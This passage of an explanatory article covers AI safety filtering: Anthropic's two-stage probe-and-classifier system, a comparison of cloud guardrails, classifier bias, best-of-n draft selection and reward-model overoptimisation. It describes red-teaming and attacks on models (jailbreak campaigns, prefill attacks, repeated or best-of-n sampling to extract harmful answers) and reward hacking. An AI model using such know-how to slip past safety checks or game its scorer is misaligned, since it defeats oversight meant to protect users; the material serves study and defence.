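To reduce computation, the researchers divided the work into two stages. A lightweight check screens every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because users notice them only if the second stage agrees. In the first version of this design, the lightweight check was a small language model that sent on about 10% of the traffic. The system used less than a fifth as much computation as the exchange classifier, partly because of other improvements. About 77% of the remaining computation came from the first stage because it still had to read every exchange.

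The final version uses a linear probe instead. While a model writes, it computes many numbers called activations for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

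Training the probe is harder than running it, because the probe has to judge an answer before the answer is complete, while the training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two answers start with the same harmless sentence, and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared sentence, although there is nothing wrong with it. To avoid this, the researchers give each position t in the answer a weight:

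w(t) = exp(z(t) / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions

Here z is the probe's raw score, which is positive when harm is more likely than not, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly high scores dominate. If an answer has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. The two harmless positions barely count, so training doesn't push their scores up. In a harmless answer, the same rule puts most of the weight on the probe's worst false alarm, which is useful because a single flag can stop the whole answer. The researchers also average the scores over 16 tokens during training, which prevents one odd word from causing a flag.

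When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scores the exchange too. The system then combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives it −3 (5%), the final score is −0.25 (44%). With a threshold of 50%, the system would let the exchange through, although the probe alone would have flagged it.

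Combining a probe with a separate classifier works better than using either alone, apparently because they make different mistakes. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe also flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did, which the classifier can correct as the second stage.

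Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system as a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system's verdicts normally have no effect on users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the stronger second-stage check, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or 500 queries in a million. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1% extra computation.

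The company also had people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one high-risk failure and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but the paid testers had found no universal jailbreak in the earlier two-stage version either, and experts outside the programme did find one, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

Anthropic made all these measurements itself. Outsiders carried out the attacks, but the company's staff built the classifiers, and language models graded the answers. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not subjects such as self-harm that a pharmacy would screen for.

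### Did refusals really fall from 0.38% to 0.05%?

Anthropic presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is how much Claude's refusal rate rose when the classifiers were added. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, including any it was right to flag.

Cunningham and colleagues also report refusal rates for all four designs on production traffic, which allows a fairer comparison:

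| Design | Share of production queries refused | High-risk failures per million attempts | Computing cost relative to the earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150% |
| Two stages, starting with a small model | 0.036% | 8.8 | 27.8% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5% |

On this measure, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, but its clearest advantage is its lower cost.

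None of these figures shows how many flags were false alarms. Real requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably very rare. If 50 queries in a million were harmful and the system caught them all, 450 of its 500 flags would be false alarms.

### Errors that fall on some users more than others

An average error rate can hide large differences between users. In 2024, Anthropic studied its existing classifiers with Clio, a tool that has Claude summarise and group conversations so that staff can find patterns without reading each one. The classifiers had missed some harmful conversations in which users asked for translations. They had also wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat, and job seekers who wanted help with their own CVs, because a CV contains personal information. The study came before both versions of Constitutional Classifiers, so it doesn't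 show what those miss. Anthropic included translated texts in the training examples for the first version, which may reduce the translation errors.

Some classifiers flag too much in a particular language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) examined Perspective, a Google service that scores how toxic a comment is. Perspective gave German texts higher scores than texts in other languages, even when the researchers compared translations. A website that used the same threshold for both languages would remove about four times as many tweets in German as in English.

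False alarms can also affect people who mention a particular group. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) traced one such problem to the training examples, comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. A classifier trained on them therefore gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Choosing keywords by their odds ratio, as Fei and colleagues did for their school filter, could lead to the same mistake if the keywords were chosen from these comments. Dixon and colleagues reduced the problem by adding more harmless texts containing such words.

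A company can look for these differences by measuring false alarms separately for each language and for messages that mention each group. The pharmacy might find that its classifier rarely blocks questions about blood pressure but often blocks questions about HIV medicine, a difference that an average across all customers would hide.

### Three commercial platforms on the same prompts

The filters that companies can rent also vary a lot. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers turned on every safety filter at its strictest setting, used the same underlying model throughout and finished testing before 10 March 2025. They used 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 harmful ones that had succeeded against models in earlier tests.

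Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems and so benefits if the platforms' own filters look inadequate. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison because Unit 42 didn't name the platforms. However, one platform did quite well, so the results don't serve only the company's interests.

The first two columns of figures show what the filters did with users' prompts. The last two apply the same rates to a million requests of which 1,000 are harmful:

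| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Harmful prompts blocked, of 123 | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 65 | about 1,000 | 35% |
| 2 | 6 | 112 | about 6,000 | 13% |
| 3 | 131 | 114 | about 131,000 | 0.7% |

Platform 3 caught two more harmful prompts than Platform 2 but had 125 more false alarms. Platform 1 rarely blocked a harmless prompt but caught little more than half of the harmful ones. The blocked and missed harmful prompts add up to 123 for Platforms 2 and 3, but Unit 42 reports only 65 blocked and 51 missed for Platform 1, which leaves seven unaccounted for. The precision figures are rough, especially for Platform 1, which had only one false alarm. They also apply to real use only if customers send the same kinds of harmless prompts as those in the test set.

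Most of the false alarms were on mathematics questions and code reviews, not on the harmless prompts with alarming words that the researchers had included, such as a question about what "kill switch" means in software. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were mathematics questions, 25 were requests to review computer code, and only six were general-knowledge questions. All six of Platform 2's were code reviews. A company would probably not have predicted that mathematics questions would be blocked. Unit 42 doesn't show which part of each platform's filter was responsible, so some of these blocks may not have come from a classifier.

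In a separate test, the researchers turned off the prompt filters and tested only the output filters. The model refused 109 of the 123 harmful prompts by itself, which left 14 for the output filters. Platform 1 stopped 9 of these, Platform 2 stopped 13 and Platform 3 stopped 8. Platform 3 had the strictest prompt filter but the weakest output filter, though with only 14 cases this ranking could easily be due to chance.

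### What a word list still does better

A keyword filter is much faster than a classifier and uses much less computation. It can check a short message in a fraction of a millisecond on an ordinary computer, while a separate classifier has to run a neural network over the text. A probe adds almost no computation, but it needs the model's activations, so the pharmacy can't build one if it rents a model through an interface that returns only text.

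A word list is also easier to predict. It gives the same result on the same text every time, and the pharmacy can tell a customer which entry caused a block. Adding an entry changes the result only for texts that match it. Retraining a classifier can change its result on any text, so the company has to test the whole system again.

This makes a word list especially useful when the problem is one known string. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a batch of tablets numbered PX4471, but a pharmacy's chatbot still tells customers the batch is safe. The pharmacy can add the number to its list within minutes and redirect anyone who mentions it to the recall notice. Anthropic says it can rapidly adapt its constitution to new attacks, but a new rule takes effect only after the company has generated examples and retrained the classifiers. The batch number is also a better entry than "David Mayer", because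 it identifies only one batch and customers have little reason to type it except to ask about those tablets.

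## How does choosing the least harmful of several drafts reduce bad answers?

When a keyword filter or a classifier blocks an answer, the customer usually gets a stock message instead. Best-of-n selection gives the chatbot other answers to send. In the pharmacy example, two of the four paracetamol drafts were good. If the chatbot released a draft at random, it would give a bad answer half the time. If it releases the highest-scoring draft, it gives a good answer whenever the scorer ranks either good draft first.

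Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, define the procedure formally. For a request x, the model writes n drafts, y₁ to yₙ, independently of each other. The scorer r gives each draft a number, r(x, yᵢ), and the chatbot releases

y* = the draft yᵢ with the largest r(x, yᵢ)

Choosing among drafts requires a temperature above zero, because at zero the company would pay for n nearly identical drafts. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) count repeated drafting as test-time scaling, their term for using extra computation to improve a model's output while the model is in use.

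### Training a scorer on pairs of answers

A scorer usually starts as a language model. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, engineers replace the last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for a request and its answer. The company then shows people two answers to the same request and asks which is better, because comparing answers is much easier for them than writing an ideal one. In one of the survey's examples, the request is to name the president of South Africa. One answer is "Jacob Zuma", and the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

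The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, it is about 82%. Training adjusts the scorer's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. When a person prefers A, training raises A's score and lowers B's. In this example, the adjustment would be about four and a half times as strong if the two scores were swapped.

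Adding 5 to every score would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so the scores show only how answers compare. This is enough for choosing the best draft, but a score of 2 doesn't mean that a draft is safe. If all four drafts are dangerous, one of them still ranks first, so a chatbot that should decline to answer in such cases also needs a threshold.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid this problem by training their harm scorer on single answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe. The scorer outputs a probability of harm, which is meaningful on its own. They argue that training on pairs can even push a safe answer's score into the unsafe range because people repeatedly compared it with even safer answers.

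### The arithmetic with a perfect scorer

Suppose the scorer always rates a harmless draft above a harmful one, and each draft is harmful with probability p. The chatbot then releases a harmful answer only if all n drafts are harmful, which has the probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If p = 0.1, choosing the least harmful of four drafts reduces the risk of a bad answer from one in ten to one in 10,000. Beirami and colleagues use p = 1/2, where each extra draft halves the risk.

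These numbers are too good for real traffic, because p isn't the same for every request. Most of the pharmacy's customers ask about opening hours or how to take a tablet, and the model rarely gets those badly wrong. A few ask questions that it handles badly nearly every time. Suppose p is 0.01 for 90% of requests and 0.91 for the other 10%. The average is still 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10, but extra drafts help far less:

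| Drafts | Harmful answers if p is 0.10 for every request | Harmful answers with the 90/10 mix | Harmful answers to the hard requests alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 91% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.3% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 6.9% | 69% |
| 16 | practically 0 | 2.2% | 22% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 0.02% | 0.2% |

With 16 drafts per request, a million requests lead to about 22,000 harmful answers, practically all of them to the 100,000 hard requests. The chatbot needs 49 drafts to bring the risk on a hard request below 1%, which is the risk on an easy request with a single draft.

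The drafts in this example are still independent, but it is a mistake to raise the average risk to the 16th power when the risk varies between requests. A company can avoid this mistake by having the model answer each test request many times and counting the requests for which few or no drafts are acceptable.

Users can also send the same request more than once. If a hard request carries a 22% risk each time, a user who sends it ten times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Beirami and colleagues mention that other researchers have used best-of-n as an attack, in which the attacker generates many answers and keeps the worst.

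### Anthropic's experiment with sixteen drafts

In an early test of draft selection against people trying to defeat it, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make a chatbot say harmful or offensive things. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* reports 38,961 attempts, most one to four messages long. After each message, the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end of each attempt, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

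The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of four kinds of model and didn't tell them which:

- The plain model had seen one sample conversation, just enough to make it behave like a chatbot.
- The prompted model had seen 14 sample conversations in which the chatbot was helpful, honest and harmless.
- In the selection system, the prompted model wrote 16 drafts, and a scorer picked the two least harmful for the worker to see.
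- The fourth model had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that changes a model's weights so that its answers get higher scores.

Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights. The selection system and RLHF used the same kind of scorer, trained on the workers' choices between pairs of answers. Most of these pairs came from attacks on the largest prompted model, which is why the researchers collected far more attacks on it (17,739) than on any other. They didn't define "harmful" and left that judgement to the workers.

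Workers rated the selection system the hardest to make misbehave at every model size, and their ratings showed no clear trend with size. The 14 sample conversations made no noticeable difference to the ratings, which surprised the researchers because such examples had reduced toxic answers in their earlier tests with fixed prompts. When measured by the harmlessness score of the worst answer in each conversation, the RLHF models improved as they grew, and the largest did as well as the largest selection system.

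The researchers calculated the second measure with the same harmlessness scorer that the system uses to pick drafts, so the system will naturally do well on it. Ganguli and colleagues make the same point about their RLHF models. The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. Three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations again, none of them from the selection system. Their agreement with the original worker on whether an attack had succeeded was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, although the main results held when the researchers adjusted for each worker's skill.

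The test was harsher than ordinary best-of-n selection in one respect, because workers saw the two best drafts out of 16 and could find a harmful answer even if the top draft was fine. With a perfect scorer and a 90% chance that each draft is harmful (p = 0.9), all 16 drafts are harmful 19% of the time, but the worker sees at least one harmful answer 51% of the time, because that happens whenever at least 15 drafts are harmful. The researchers tried only 16 drafts, so we can't tell from their results how much four or eight would have achieved.

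Selection also left many harmful answers. In one published conversation, the system first answered a harmful question and began to back away only as the requests got worse. From reading the conversations, the researchers had the impression that the system tended to avoid harm by being evasive, but they didn't measure this.

### Keeping evasive drafts from winning

Evasive answers are a natural result of choosing the least harmful draft, because a draft that says almost nothing can hardly do any harm. To counter this, Anthropic trained its scorer to value helpfulness as well, but the system still tended to evade. The result depends on how the two qualities are combined. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot has three drafts about paracetamol, each with a helpfulness score and a probability of harm (the numbers are invented):

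| Draft | Helpfulness | Harm | Score with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the maximum dose and says whom to call after taking too much | 2.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| B: gives the maximum dose and describes at length how much would be fatal | 3.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| C: tells the customer to ask a pharmacist | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

If only harm counts, C wins, and the customer learns nothing. If only helpfulness counts, B wins. Pandit and colleagues combine the two with this formula, which produced the last column:

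score = helpfulness − λ × max(0, harm − d)

Here d is the highest acceptable probability of harm, and λ is the penalty for exceeding it. In the example, d = 0.5 and λ = 10. Draft B exceeds the limit by 0.3 and loses 3 points, so A has the highest score. Drafts below the limit lose nothing, so C scores no higher for being even safer than A. With λ = 2, B would lose only 0.6 points and have the highest score.

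Pandit and colleagues prove that if at least one draft is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen draft exceeds the limit by at most a small margin. The proof applies to the scorer's estimates, so it guarantees a harmless answer only if those estimates are right.

A system can also discard every draft that fails a safety check and then rank the rest by quality. In the example, this removes B and picks A. Google has described this order for LaMDA, a conversational model that preceded Gemini, but that is weak evidence of what Gemini does now. Google called the July 2024 edition of *An overview of the Gemini app* a living document, to be updated as the app changes.

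Discarding drafts that fail a safety check gives nearly the same results as penalising them heavily, as long as at least one draft is acceptable. If none is, a chatbot that discards them has nothing to release, whereas one that only penalises them can still release the highest-scoring draft.

### What ten drafts added in a 2025 test

Pandit and colleagues report that their model, CS-RLHF, gave more than 90% safe answers when it chose from ten drafts, compared with about 60% for an earlier model, Safe-RLHF. Both models had gone through safety training, and both chose from ten drafts, so the gap doesn't show what selection contributes. A separate test with one draft per request makes this clearer:

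| | Safe-RLHF | CS-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, one draft | 64.0% | 93.6% |
| Safe, best of ten | 61% (49 of 80) | 95% (76 of 80) |
| Safe and helpful, one draft | 59.2% | 90.3% |
| Safe and helpful, best of ten | 55% (44 of 80) | 91% (73 of 80) |

The gap already existed with one draft. The two tests used different random samples of requests, so the small differences between one draft and ten don't mean much. But if selection had a large benefit, it should have been visible for Safe-RLHF, which had plenty of room to improve.

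With a perfect scorer and the same risk on every request, choosing among ten drafts should have cut Safe-RLHF's rate of unsafe answers from 36% to about one in 27,000, but 31 of the 80 chosen answers were unsafe. Either the model failed on the same requests in draft after draft, like the hard requests in the table of pⁿ, or the scorer chose unsafe drafts when safe ones were available. The published counts can't separate these explanations because they cover only the chosen drafts. A count of the requests with at least one safe draft among the ten would separate them.

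### How far selection moves a model from its usual answers

Selection can change more than the share of harmful answers. If the scorer gives higher marks to long or formal drafts, the chatbot's answers will become longer or more formal too. Researchers measure the total change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each released answer, they divide its probability with selection by its probability without it and take the natural logarithm of the result. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over all released answers, in units called nats. For best-of-n selection, it has an upper limit:

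divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

For 16 drafts, this limit is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. This means that a released answer is, on geometric average, at most about 6.3 times (e^1.84) as likely as it would be if the model wrote a single draft. The limit grows slowly with the number of drafts, from 0.64 nats for four to 3.17 for 64.

The chatbot can release an answer only if it is among the n drafts, so choosing among them can make an answer at most n times as likely. If the model writes a very good reply to a suicidal customer once in 1,000 tries, a chatbot that chooses from 16 drafts will send such a reply at most 16 times in 1,000, however good the scorer is.

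Many earlier papers treated the formula for the divergence as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most double the better answer's probability, from 50% to 100%, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with the number of drafts. For long answers, where the model almost never writes the same text twice, the formula is very close. If no answer has a probability above one in 100,000, it is off by less than 0.005 nats for 16 drafts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same limit in a different way and adds limits for other measures of distance.

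A small divergence suggests that the model keeps most of its abilities, so the goal is to gain as much as possible per nat of divergence. The gain can be measured by the win rate, which is the chance that the scorer ranks the selected answer above a fresh single draft. The win rate is at most n/(n + 1), or 94% for 16 drafts, because the fresh draft has one chance in 17 of being the best of all 17. Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning for the same divergence. But neither divergence nor win rate measures safety, since a scorer that preferred the most dangerous draft would have the same limit of 1.84 nats and the same win rate by its own ranking.

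### Paying once or paying for every answer

With 16 drafts, the model generates about 16 times as much text for each answer, and the scorer has to process all of it. Ganguli and colleagues contrast this with RLHF, which takes a lot of computation during training but adds almost none per answer afterwards. Both methods need a scorer, so the comparison can leave out the cost of building one. Suppose RLHF training costs $100,000, writing a draft costs $0.001 and scoring it costs $0.0001. The 15 extra drafts and 16 scores then add 15 × $0.001 + 16 × $0.0001 = $0.0166 to each answer, so training becomes cheaper after about six million answers. A small pharmacy may never send that many, but a large chatbot company might in a day.

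Companies can also use selection to produce training data. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta trained Llama 2, an open model, on answers picked by best-of-n. This moves the extra computation back into training, but it also changes the model's weights, so the company can no longer just switch the control off.

Drafting one answer at a time can save most of the computation if the scorer can judge whether a draft is acceptable without comparing it with others. The chatbot stops at the first acceptable draft and gives up after 16. With the 90/10 mix of requests and a perfect scorer, it would write about 1.8 drafts per request on average and have no acceptable draft for only 2.2% of requests. However, a customer with a hard question would have to wait for up to 16 drafts in a row, whereas a model can write 16 drafts at the same time.

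Tree search is also meant to save computation. A program scores incomplete drafts, drops the bad ones and continues the others in several directions. This works well in mathematics, but Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SAFFRON-1* that it was worse than best-of-n at preventing harmful answers. They tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, against an attack in which the attacker writes the first few words of a harmful answer and the model continues it. Without a defence, 89.7% of the attacks on one set of requests succeeded. With equal computation, best-of-n reduced this to 58.2%, while two kinds of tree search reduced it to 75.8% and 79.4%.

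Tree search takes a lot of computation because the scorer has to run repeatedly while the model is writing. Doubling the number of continuations one version explored at each step, from two to four, cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 78.1% to 56.2%, but raised computation from about 122 trillion operations to 320 trillion. The researchers' own method, Saffron-1, uses a scorer that rates every possible next token in a single run. With the same amount of computation as the other methods, it reduced the share of successful attacks to 40.9%. It needed roughly 60 trillion operations to reach about 40%, compared with about 190 trillion for the best older method.

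Even with Saffron-1, safety improves slowly as the search gets wider. The attack succeeded 82.7% of the time when the program kept one partial draft at each step, 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64. Partial drafts in a tree share their beginnings, so pⁿ doesn't apply to them directly, but the slow improvement again suggests that some requests are much harder than others. The test also stopped each answer after at most 32 tokens, about two sentences, so it couldn't detect harmful details that would come later.

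Saffron-1's answers were less repetitive than those of a model trained to resist the same attack. That model began 77% of its replies with the same refusal. In one published example, a user asks about suicide, and Saffron-1 declines to give a method but offers support and suggests a crisis line. The researchers chose which examples to publish, so the examples show only that searching for a safe answer can produce something better than a stock refusal.

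## What happens when the scorer that chooses the draft is wrong?

If the scorer were perfect, extra drafts would never make an answer less safe. But real scorers make mistakes, and because best-of-n selection always releases the draft with the highest score, it tends to pick drafts that the scorer has overrated.

Suppose the pharmacy's scorer has learned to like polite, detailed answers that recommend talking to a pharmacist. One paracetamol draft in 100 has all these qualities but gives the daily maximum as ten tablets, and the scorer rates it above every correct draft. If the chatbot writes a single draft, it gives this answer 1% of the time. If it writes n drafts, it gives this answer whenever at least one of them is of this kind, which has the probability

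1 − 0.99ⁿ

This is about 15% for 16 drafts and 47% for 64. Choosing from more drafts by an imperfect score eventually makes the real result worse, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

Selection still removes the bad drafts that the scorer recognises. If another 10% of drafts are obviously harmful and the scorer always ranks them last, the chatbot releases one only when every draft it is choosing among is obviously harmful.

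| Drafts | Releases an obviously harmful draft | Releases an overrated harmful draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 16 | practically 0 | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 64 | practically 0 | 47.4% | 47.4% |

Two drafts work best here. With 12 or more, the chatbot does worse than it would with no selection at all.

### An experiment with an artificial judge

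*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, OpenAI, 2022) made the first systematic measurement of this effect. Human judges would have had to make an enormous number of judgements, so the researchers instead used a "gold" scorer, a model with 6 billion weights, and treated its verdicts as the truth. The gold scorer compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these comparisons. A small scorer then chose among a language model's drafts, and the gold scorer rated the draft it chose.

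As the number of drafts grew, the gold score of the chosen draft first rose and then fell, while the small scorer's own ratings kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that a short formula describes the gold score well:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of how far selection moves a model from its usual answers. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the scorer's errors reduce that gain. The gold score peaks at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the gold score would be 0.64 for four drafts and 0.90 for 16. It would peak at 1.00 near 150 drafts and fall back to 0.66 by 60,000. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

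Larger scorers and more training comparisons both raised the gold score, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. When a larger model wrote the drafts, selection improved the results less because the drafts were better to begin with, and the gold score still peaked at almost the same divergence.

Random noise in the scores can't fully explain the decline. If a draft's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width, each extra point of score reflects, on average, half a point of real quality. Generating more drafts would then improve quality by less than the scores rise, but wouldn't reduce it. For the gold score to fall, the scorer's errors have to get worse on unusual drafts. Gao and colleagues give the example of a scorer trained only on cases where longer answers were better, which keeps rewarding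 length even when extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, they had seen models produce very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

The gold scorer is only a stand-in for people. In a real product, the scorer can mispredict what the labellers would say, and the labellers can misjudge what is good for the user. The experiment includes only the first kind of error, so its curves show the general pattern, but the pharmacy can't use them to look up a safe number of drafts.

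### When more drafts help and when they hurt

Later work explains why a scorer can help with a few drafts and do damage with many. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect. Let p be the probability that a draft is correct, and q the probability that the scorer rates a random correct draft above a random incorrect one. Going from one draft to two changes the chance of releasing a correct answer by

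p × (1 − p) × (2q − 1)

so the second draft helps if the scorer gets more than half of such pairs right.

With many drafts, this average accuracy hardly matters, because the only real competitors are the highest-scoring correct draft and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, the group with the wider curve eventually wins, even if its average is lower. If incorrect drafts have the wider curve, the chance of a correct answer eventually falls towards zero. Yano and colleagues estimate where the best incorrect draft catches up with the best correct one:

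n* = exp((difference between the averages)² / (2 × (difference between the widths)²))

Suppose correct drafts score one point higher on average and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect drafts is 1.5, n* is about seven drafts. If it is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. Given one correct and one incorrect draft, the scorer would rank the correct one higher 71% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second, so a company that tests its scorer only on pairs could easily miss the difference. The formula roughly estimates the number of drafts at which the two groups' top scores are equal, and the best number of drafts may be different.

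Even if generating more drafts eventually leads an imperfect scorer to a correct one, the probability of failure falls more slowly than with a perfect scorer. If the scorer is perfect, doubling the number of drafts squares that probability, so 1% becomes 0.01%. If the scorer is imperfect and its scores follow bell curves, the probability falls roughly as a power of the number of drafts, so doubling the drafts might only halve it.

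Yano and colleagues also propose a way to stop early without knowing which drafts are correct. A program fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the curve with the higher average as the correct drafts, and stops drafting if it estimates that more drafts would do harm. But this is wrong for exactly the requests where the scorer gives incorrect drafts higher scores on average.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They prove that best-of-n selection gets worse once the number of drafts passes a critical point. They also prove that for any method that chooses among a model's drafts with an imperfect scorer, the worst-case shortfall from a good answer grows with the scorer's error and with how rarely the model writes such an answer. A better selection rule can avoid some of the damage, but it can't make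 up for information missing from the scorer.

The remaining option is to train the scorer on more comparisons, but this improves results only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran an experiment like Gao's with a judge of 70 billion weights and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the scorers on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and had them choose from up to 8,192 drafts. The best result each scorer reached grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would require a total of about 1.2 billion. A plain logarithm fits the smallest scorers almost as well and gives a total of 150 million, which is still far more than a pharmacy could collect.

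Aouad and colleagues found the same growth when they made the judge inconsistent enough to change about a third of its verdicts, though the fit was a little looser. Their theory also implies that the useful number of drafts depends on the training data. A company that uses too few drafts wastes some of what its scorer has learned, but using too many risks overoptimisation.

### When the best draft is still unacceptable

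The chatbot needs a minimum score below which it declines to answer, in case all the drafts are bad. Scores learned only from comparing pairs of answers can't provide that minimum, because they only rank answers to the same request. The company therefore also needs answers that people have labelled individually, like those Pandit and colleagues used.

Even then, every extra draft is another chance to slip through. Suppose all 16 drafts are unacceptable and each has a 5% chance of wrongly passing the threshold. At least one passes with probability

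1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56%

The chatbot then releases that draft because it has the highest score. To bring the 56% back down to 5%, the pharmacy would need a threshold that each bad draft passes only 0.32% of the time. A threshold tested on single drafts is therefore much too lenient when the chatbot picks the best of 16.

A well-chosen threshold can still improve the answers users see. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that answers factual questions and quotes its evidence. A scorer ranks its drafts, and GopherCite can decline to answer if even the best one scores too low. On questions people had typed into Google, human raters judged 80% of its answers good. When it declined the third of questions with the lowest scores, they judged 90% of the remaining answers good. On questions from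 a forum where people ask for simple explanations, the share rose from 67% to 80%.

For 300 questions of each kind, these percentages work out as follows:

| | Search questions | Forum questions |
|---|---|---|
| Good and bad answers if it answers all 300 | 240 good, 60 bad | 201 good, 99 bad |
| Good and bad answers if it answers 200 | 180 good, 20 bad | 160 good, 40 bad |
| Answers withheld | 60 good, 40 bad | 41 good, 59 bad |

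On search questions, abstaining removed two thirds of the bad answers, but most of the answers it withheld were good. On the harder forum questions, most of the withheld answers were bad. Abstaining therefore loses fewer good answers for each bad one it removes when the model does poorly. Whether it is worth losing 60 good answers to avoid 40 mistakes depends on how serious the mistakes are. It probably is for questions about paracetamol doses, but probably not for questions about opening hours.

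### Raising the threshold with each batch

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, try to fix both problems with minimum scores. To give the score a fixed meaning, they train the scorer on choices among two answers and a third option, "neither". The "neither" option always has a score of zero, so a positive score means that a typical labeller would rather have the answer than none. The chatbot then writes its drafts in small batches. After each batch, it checks whether the best draft so far is above a threshold, and stops if it is. The threshold rises with the total number of drafts N, according to the rule

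F(τ)ᴺ = F(0)

F(x) is the share of drafts that score x or less, measured on requests so hard that the model almost never writes an acceptable draft. The rule picks a threshold τ such that the best of N of these drafts scores above τ no more often than a single draft scores above zero. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the threshold was 0.26 for four drafts, 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32.

The rule doesn't fully correct for checking after every batch, because each check gives a bad draft another chance to pass. If a single bad draft has a 5% chance of passing, the total chance is about 7% with two equal batches and 13% with eight.

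Rho and Lee tested the method on film reviews. A very small model had to continue negative reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier acted as the labeller. With a fixed threshold of zero, the scorer wrongly accepted 104 answers when the model wrote one draft and 210 when it wrote 32, even though the average answer improved. Two batches of 16 with rising thresholds reduced the 210 to 63:

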